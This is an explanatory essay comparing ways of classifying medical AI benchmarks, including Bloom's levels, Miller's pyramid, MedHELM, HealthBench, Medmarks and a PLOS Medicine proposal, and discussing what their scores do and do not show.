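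Tests designed for images have produced similar results. *Mirage: The Illusion of Visual Understanding* reports that a model reached first place on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to the X-rays. Leading models also wrote detailed descriptions of images they had not been given, including signs of disease. Their scores dropped markedly when the researchers told them to guess without the image, even though they had the same information as before. The high scores therefore depended partly on letting the models respond as though they had the images.

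A model that answers an X-ray question from the text alone isn't always at fault. A good radiologist also uses the patient's history, and a question that mentions a smoker who is coughing blood makes one diagnosis likely before anyone looks at the X-ray. If the text is enough to answer the question, it is wrongly labelled as a test of whether a model can read X-rays, even if a student would naturally look at the image first.

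Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, address this by studying "routes", the parts of a question sufficient to support an answer. They give a model the full question, then remove parts of it and check whether its answer stays the same. Across 13 open-model set-ups, accuracy with the full input was 62.6%, and they conclude that such scores substantially overstate how well the models reason from images. Their method requires no theory of the model's inner workings, which makes it more dependable than reading the model's explanations.

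### Can the levels describe the task alone?

Someone can defend Bloom-style tests without claiming anything about how machines think. On this view, "application" describes what a task requires, and a model that completes the task has met that requirement, whatever method it used. Examiners already assess people this way. A driving examiner doesn't need to know how a candidate judged the distance when parking, and could use the same test for a car that parks itself.

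Parking in a driving test is the same activity as parking in the street, and full-case tests come fairly close to matching real medical work in this way. A model that orders a urine test and changes its plan after reading the result has done part of a doctor's job, though in a simplified setting. Interpreting results at the decision level therefore requires few assumptions about how the model thinks. The weaknesses of these tests have more to do with scoring and with how closely the simulated patients resemble real ones.

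Exam questions are different, because no job involves choosing one of five enzymes from a list. The score matters only as a sign of what the test-taker could do elsewhere. We have some reason to think that a student who reasons through the vignette is using an ability that will also help on the ward, but if a model answered by matching a familiar pattern, its score may show only that it can match that pattern. A description of the task cannot establish whether the ability carries over, so the defence helps least at the application level.

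The levels remain useful for planning a benchmark. A developer who finds that 90% of the questions test isolated facts knows that the benchmark leaves out most of medicine, whether a model answers them by reasoning or by recall. Four clinicians also rated Zhou and colleagues' three levels as increasingly difficult, so the order has some meaning for the doctors who would use the results.

To make a stronger claim about a particular model, researchers would have to check what a question requires of that model. They could adapt the Dutch rule, which classifies a question by whether a student needs the patient's details to answer it. They could delete those details and see whether the model still chose the right enzyme more often than chance. If it did, the question would count as recall for that model, whether the model had memorised the question or used a clue in the options. The same question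 might then be recall for one model and application for another, so a fair comparison would have to use only questions that neither model could answer without the patient's details.

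## Which other ways of dividing medical tests compete with Bloom's levels?

Bloom's levels sort questions by the kind of thinking they require, which nobody can observe directly in a model. Rival schemes sort tests by something easier to observe, such as the setting the model works in, the job it does, or how many models fail them. They also cover skills that Bloom's levels leave out, such as reassuring a patient or writing up a visit, but most make it harder to tell whether a model lacked a fact or failed to apply it.

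### Miller's pyramid

George Miller introduced his pyramid of clinical competence in 1990. Its four levels describe what a clinician demonstrates:

- "Knows" means remembering the facts.
- "Knows how" means working out what to do with them.
- "Shows how" means performing the task under controlled conditions, for example with an actor who plays the patient.
- "Does" means performing it in real practice.

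On Miller's scale, a student who writes an excellent essay on examining the heart has only reached "knows how", because nobody has watched the student use a stethoscope. Bloom's levels don't distinguish between describing a skill and performing it. Miller's levels, however, don't measure how much thought a task takes, so taking an actor's pulse ("shows how") ranks above choosing between two cancer treatments on paper ("knows how").

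In *MedQA-CS*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that multiple-choice benchmarks test only the two lower levels. To test "shows how", they adapted practice material for the clinical skills part of the US licensing exam, in which students interviewed and examined actors. They turned 44 cases, including one about a 46-year-old man with chest pain, into 1,667 items in four parts.

- In the first part, the model asks the patient a question. It scores if the question matches one on a prepared list and does not repeat an earlier one.
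- Next, it writes down which physical examinations it would perform and why. It loses marks for leaving out a necessary examination and for adding an unnecessary one.
- It then explains its findings to the patient and answers hard questions, such as whether he is going to die. The marking scheme rewards plain language and compassion.
- Finally, it lists possible diagnoses with the findings that support each one.

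A language model marks the answers. To check that the marking criteria were clear, three experts used them to score GPT-4's answers, and their scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.99. Yao and colleagues report that models scored much lower than they did on multiple-choice exams. That drop is hard to interpret because a sensible answer can lose marks on a checklist.

The second part also falls short of "shows how", because the model writes "listen to the heart for murmurs" without doing it. A student who only wrote this would be at "knows how". The conversation with the patient fits the label better, since a chatbot would actually write to patients.

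Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, extend the pyramid to five levels.

| Level | Typical tasks | Miller's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognising medical terms | Matching a patient's words to a standard term | Knows |
| 2. Sorting and triage | Choosing a department, spotting an urgent case | Knows how |
| 3. Diagnosis | Combining history, examination, tests and scans | Shows how |
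| 4. Personalised recommendations | Choosing a drug, planning an operation | Shows how / does |
| 5. Interaction and complex cases | Diagnosing over a conversation, writing a discharge summary | Does |

They tested 18 models on 1,000 items per level. Specialist medical models tended to do better at diagnosis, while large general models often did better at decision support, conversation and summaries. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that each level builds on the ones below, because the models that lead at levels 4 and 5 should also lead at level 3. A simpler explanation is that developers of general models train them heavily on conversation and following instructions. The levels may still be worth measuring separately, but they look more like different kinds of task than successive stages.

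### Can a simulation reach "does"?

A benchmark cannot test "does" as Miller defines it, because that level requires real practice. A discharge summary that a model writes from an old record won't be used in a patient's care, so Peng and colleagues' top level is still a simulation.

Some simulations come closer to real clinical work than others. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes MedAgentBench, which tests whether AI agents can do a doctor's tasks, such as ordering medications, inside a clinical record system. Placing an order takes the same steps as it would on a ward. But no patient receives the drug, so the test can't measure whether the order would help or harm anyone.

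Most of the favourable evidence about medical AI has this limitation. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, accepts that leading models can match or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but notes that most of the studies used simulated vignettes and tidy case histories, which do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Google's Boston study of its AMIE system is closer to "does", the top of the pyramid, because the patients were real, although a doctor supervised every chat. Testing at that level requires a clinical study, which a developer can't repeat for every new model.

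### Sorting by job

Hospitals buy software for particular jobs, few of which resemble exams. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) therefore sorts medical work into five categories, 22 subcategories and 121 tasks, and tests models with 37 benchmarks. When 29 clinicians reviewed an early version, they put 96.7% of the subcategories in the intended category. Clinicians can apparently tell a visit note from a billing task more reliably than raters can tell Bloom's "understand" from "apply".

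The table shows the range of scores for the nine models in the study, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Writing care instructions | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical notes | Writing up a visit | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | Listing possible diagnoses | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research | Analysing trial data | 0.65–0.75 |
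| Administration | Assigning billing codes | 0.53–0.63 |

The models did worst on administrative tasks, which is not what Bloom's levels would suggest. Finding the billing code for a diagnosis requires little of what Bloom's group called analysis or evaluation, yet the models did poorly at it. They also did poorly at calculating medical values from patient notes.

Some of the difference between categories may come from how the tasks are marked. Tasks with a fixed answer require an exact match, while a jury of three language models rates free text for accuracy, completeness and clarity. If the jury's scores are too high, writing tasks will look easier than they are. On 56 answers, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians didn't agree very closely with one another either, at 0.43.

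Dividing tests by job also groups together tests of different levels of thinking. MedQA, MedMCQA and treatment planning all fall under clinical decision support, so a low score in that category could reflect missing facts or poor planning. Coverage is uneven too, since 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 led MedHELM's public ranking with a win rate of 0.703, followed by o4-mini with 0.697, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026). A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model won. A model can have a high win rate because of many small advantages, and its rate changes when weaker or stronger models join the ranking, so 0.703 does not mean that GPT-5 did 70% of the work correctly.

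Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* also starts from jobs. It takes common tasks from a classification of occupations and weights each ability by how often those tasks require it. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with a score of 58. Only two of the index's six components, with 35% of the weight, are health tests by name. The other four cover abilities such as using software tools and reading long documents, so the index may largely reflect a model's general ability.

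### Letting doctors write the marking scheme

OpenAI built HealthBench to catch replies that are accurate but fail to tell a patient to go to hospital. The model being tested writes one reply to each of 5,000 health conversations, and a language model checks the reply against a list of scoring points that doctors wrote for that conversation. For a question about a baby with a fever, a reply might gain points for asking the baby's age and advising urgent care for a newborn, and lose points for giving a wrong dose.

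The scoring points cover accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and when to send someone to a doctor, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Only accuracy has an obvious place among Bloom's levels. The scheme gives no simple explanation for a low score, because a model can lose as many points for a cold tone as for a wrong fact. The software in the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* can break scores down by quality and by theme, but does not do so by default.

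OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports September 2026 results on four versions of the test. HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' own uses of a model.

| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

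OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to hit a scoring point:

adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The length penalty on the main version is 2.99. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 1,760 characters, and the adjustment raises its score from 56.9 to 58.3. GPT-5.5's replies averaged 2,313 characters, and its score falls from 58.4 to 56.5. There are good reasons to penalise padding, but without the adjustment GPT-5.5, the older model, would rank ahead of GPT-6 Astra on this version.

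OpenAI also believes the main version is close to a "noise ceiling", the point at which the remaining differences between models mostly reflect imperfect marking. A score of 58.3 therefore does not mean that GPT-6 Astra mishandles four conversations in ten. Scores on HealthBench Professional still differ clearly between models.

In a separate comparison by OpenAI, physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than those other physicians wrote with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. This is a strong result for written advice, but MedHELM's developers point out that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, cautious replies and does not test the back-and-forth a doctor would want from an assistant, or structured tasks such as reviewing orders.

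### Sorting by how many models fail

The simplest way to rank tests by difficulty is to run many models on them and compare the scores. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) collected 30 open benchmarks and tested 61 models. On the tests with checkable answers, average scores ranged from 0.831 on public health questions to about 0.24 on MedXpertQA, with MedQA at 0.784.

This order doesn't match Bloom's levels. MedMCQA, which consists mostly of recall questions, was harder (average score 0.656) than MedQA, which requires more inference. MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patient notes, averaged 0.439, although putting numbers into a formula is a standard example of "apply".

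A difficulty ranking can help a hospital choose a test that shows differences between the models it is considering. On the easiest set of questions about medical codes, large models scored 53 points more than the smallest ones. On MedXpertQA the difference was only 14 points, because nearly all the models did badly.

But the ranking doesn't explain why a test is hard. Warner and colleagues found that some models lost marks for giving the right option in an unexpected form, so they built a more tolerant marking program. They also noticed that some new models could correct poor reference answers, which can make a test look harder than it is.

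Difficulty rankings also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. MedQA is still in the middle of Warner and colleagues' ranking because they average scores across models, including small and old ones.

The type of answer also affected the rankings. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the tests with checkable answers but eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, where GPT-5.2 came first. An OpenAI model helped to judge nearly all the open-ended tests, which may have favoured GPT-5.2. But a Google or xAI model usually judged alongside it, so this bias probably doesn't fully explain the result. A hospital that wants written answers shouldn't choose a model by its multiple-choice score.

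### Scoring the steps

Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis when one orders a blood test and the other orders a blood test, three scans and a biopsy. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue in *PLOS Medicine* that a test should tell these doctors apart. They propose scoring the whole course of a case on three qualities:

- Action appropriateness is whether each action makes clinical sense at the point where the model takes it.
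- Process safety is whether the model avoids dangerous steps, such as recommending a drug without checking for reasons the patient shouldn't take it.
- Resource stewardship is whether it avoids unnecessary tests, procedures, referrals and costs.

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark already counts costs, but it has no separate score for safety during the diagnostic process. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also want panels of experts to define a range of acceptable practice for each case. That would avoid the main flaw in Zhou and colleagues' full-path formula, which treats one hospital's orders as the correct ones.

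*Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* makes the related argument that evaluators should accept more than one answer, as long as the reasoning is safe, suits the patient and is based on evidence. It also proposes that they mark the written reasoning. Actions can be marked more reliably than explanations, because an order for a scan shows clearly what the model did.

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* provides part of the case for scoring resource use. It found that agents with extra tools were only modestly more accurate than ordinary models and used more than ten times as much text. The extra text means the agents used more computing, but it doesn't show that they ordered needless scans, which is the waste a hospital would worry about more.

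The *PLOS Medicine* article is a proposal and reports no scores for any model. It describes such tests as likely to be expensive, because they need realistic simulations and a lot of experts' time. Experts may also struggle to agree, as the physicians who decided which scans were essential in DDx-TRACE sometimes did.

### What most benchmarks leave out

Medical benchmarks also have weaknesses unrelated to how they divide their questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* checked 56 of them against 46 criteria and found that 49 benchmarks did nothing about the risk that models had seen the questions in training, 37 had data that was not diverse or representative enough, and 31 had no clear expert review or audit of the data. Half did not follow any formal medical standard, such as the international codes for diseases.

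The audit found that nearly half the benchmarks (25) left safety and fairness out of their design, and 19 measured only one quality, such as accuracy. Many also neglected to test whether a model gives the same answer when the input is slightly messy and whether it admits uncertainty, both of which matter on a ward. Classifying questions correctly by Bloom level does not ensure that a benchmark tests either ability.

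These counts may be somewhat harsh. A language model proposed the first scores and three researchers corrected them, using only public documents, so developers who had checked for leaked questions but hadn't published the check would have lost the point.

### One dose under seven schemes

Suppose a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg needs an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys. His kidneys work poorly, so the usual dose could build up to a harmful level. Doctors often estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. For men, a standard formula is:

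clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

With a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, his clearance is (70 × 72) / (72 × 2.0), or 35 millilitres per minute. Many drugs need a smaller dose at that level.

| Scheme | Where adjusting the dose belongs |
|---|---|
| Bloom's levels | Recall if the question gives the clearance and asks for the recommended dose, application if the model must calculate the clearance, decision if it must also request the blood test |
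| Miller's pyramid | "Knows how" if the model writes down the dose, "shows how" if it places the order in a simulated record, "does" if a real patient receives the drug |
| Five-level scheme | Level 4, with other drug recommendations |
| MedHELM | Clinical decision support, probably under planning treatments |
| HealthBench | Wherever it comes up in a conversation, with scoring points that doctors write for that conversation |
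| Medmarks | Among the harder tasks, if it resembles the calculations in MedCalc-Bench |
| *PLOS Medicine* proposal | All three scores: a suitable dose, a check of kidney function before the order, and no needless repeat tests |

The decision level, "shows how" and the *PLOS Medicine* proposal all require much the same test, a simulated record in which the model has to find the creatinine result and then place an order, but their scoring criteria differ.

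The five-level scheme ranks drug recommendations above diagnosis, whereas working out a dose from a formula belongs to the third of Bloom's six levels, below the analysis that a difficult diagnosis requires. Medmarks results seem to support the five-level order, since calculations were, on average, harder for models than MedQA. But those models had no calculator, and the calculations may be much easier with one.

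HealthBench and calculation tests also score answers differently. If a patient asks a chatbot about his dose, HealthBench's doctors might reward a reply that tells him not to change it and to call his clinic, but a calculation test would give that reply no credit.

The conflict is sharpest when a model orders a safe dose by luck, without having checked the patient's creatinine. The order would match the answer key but fail on process safety under the *PLOS Medicine* proposal, because the next patient to get that dose may have worse kidney function.
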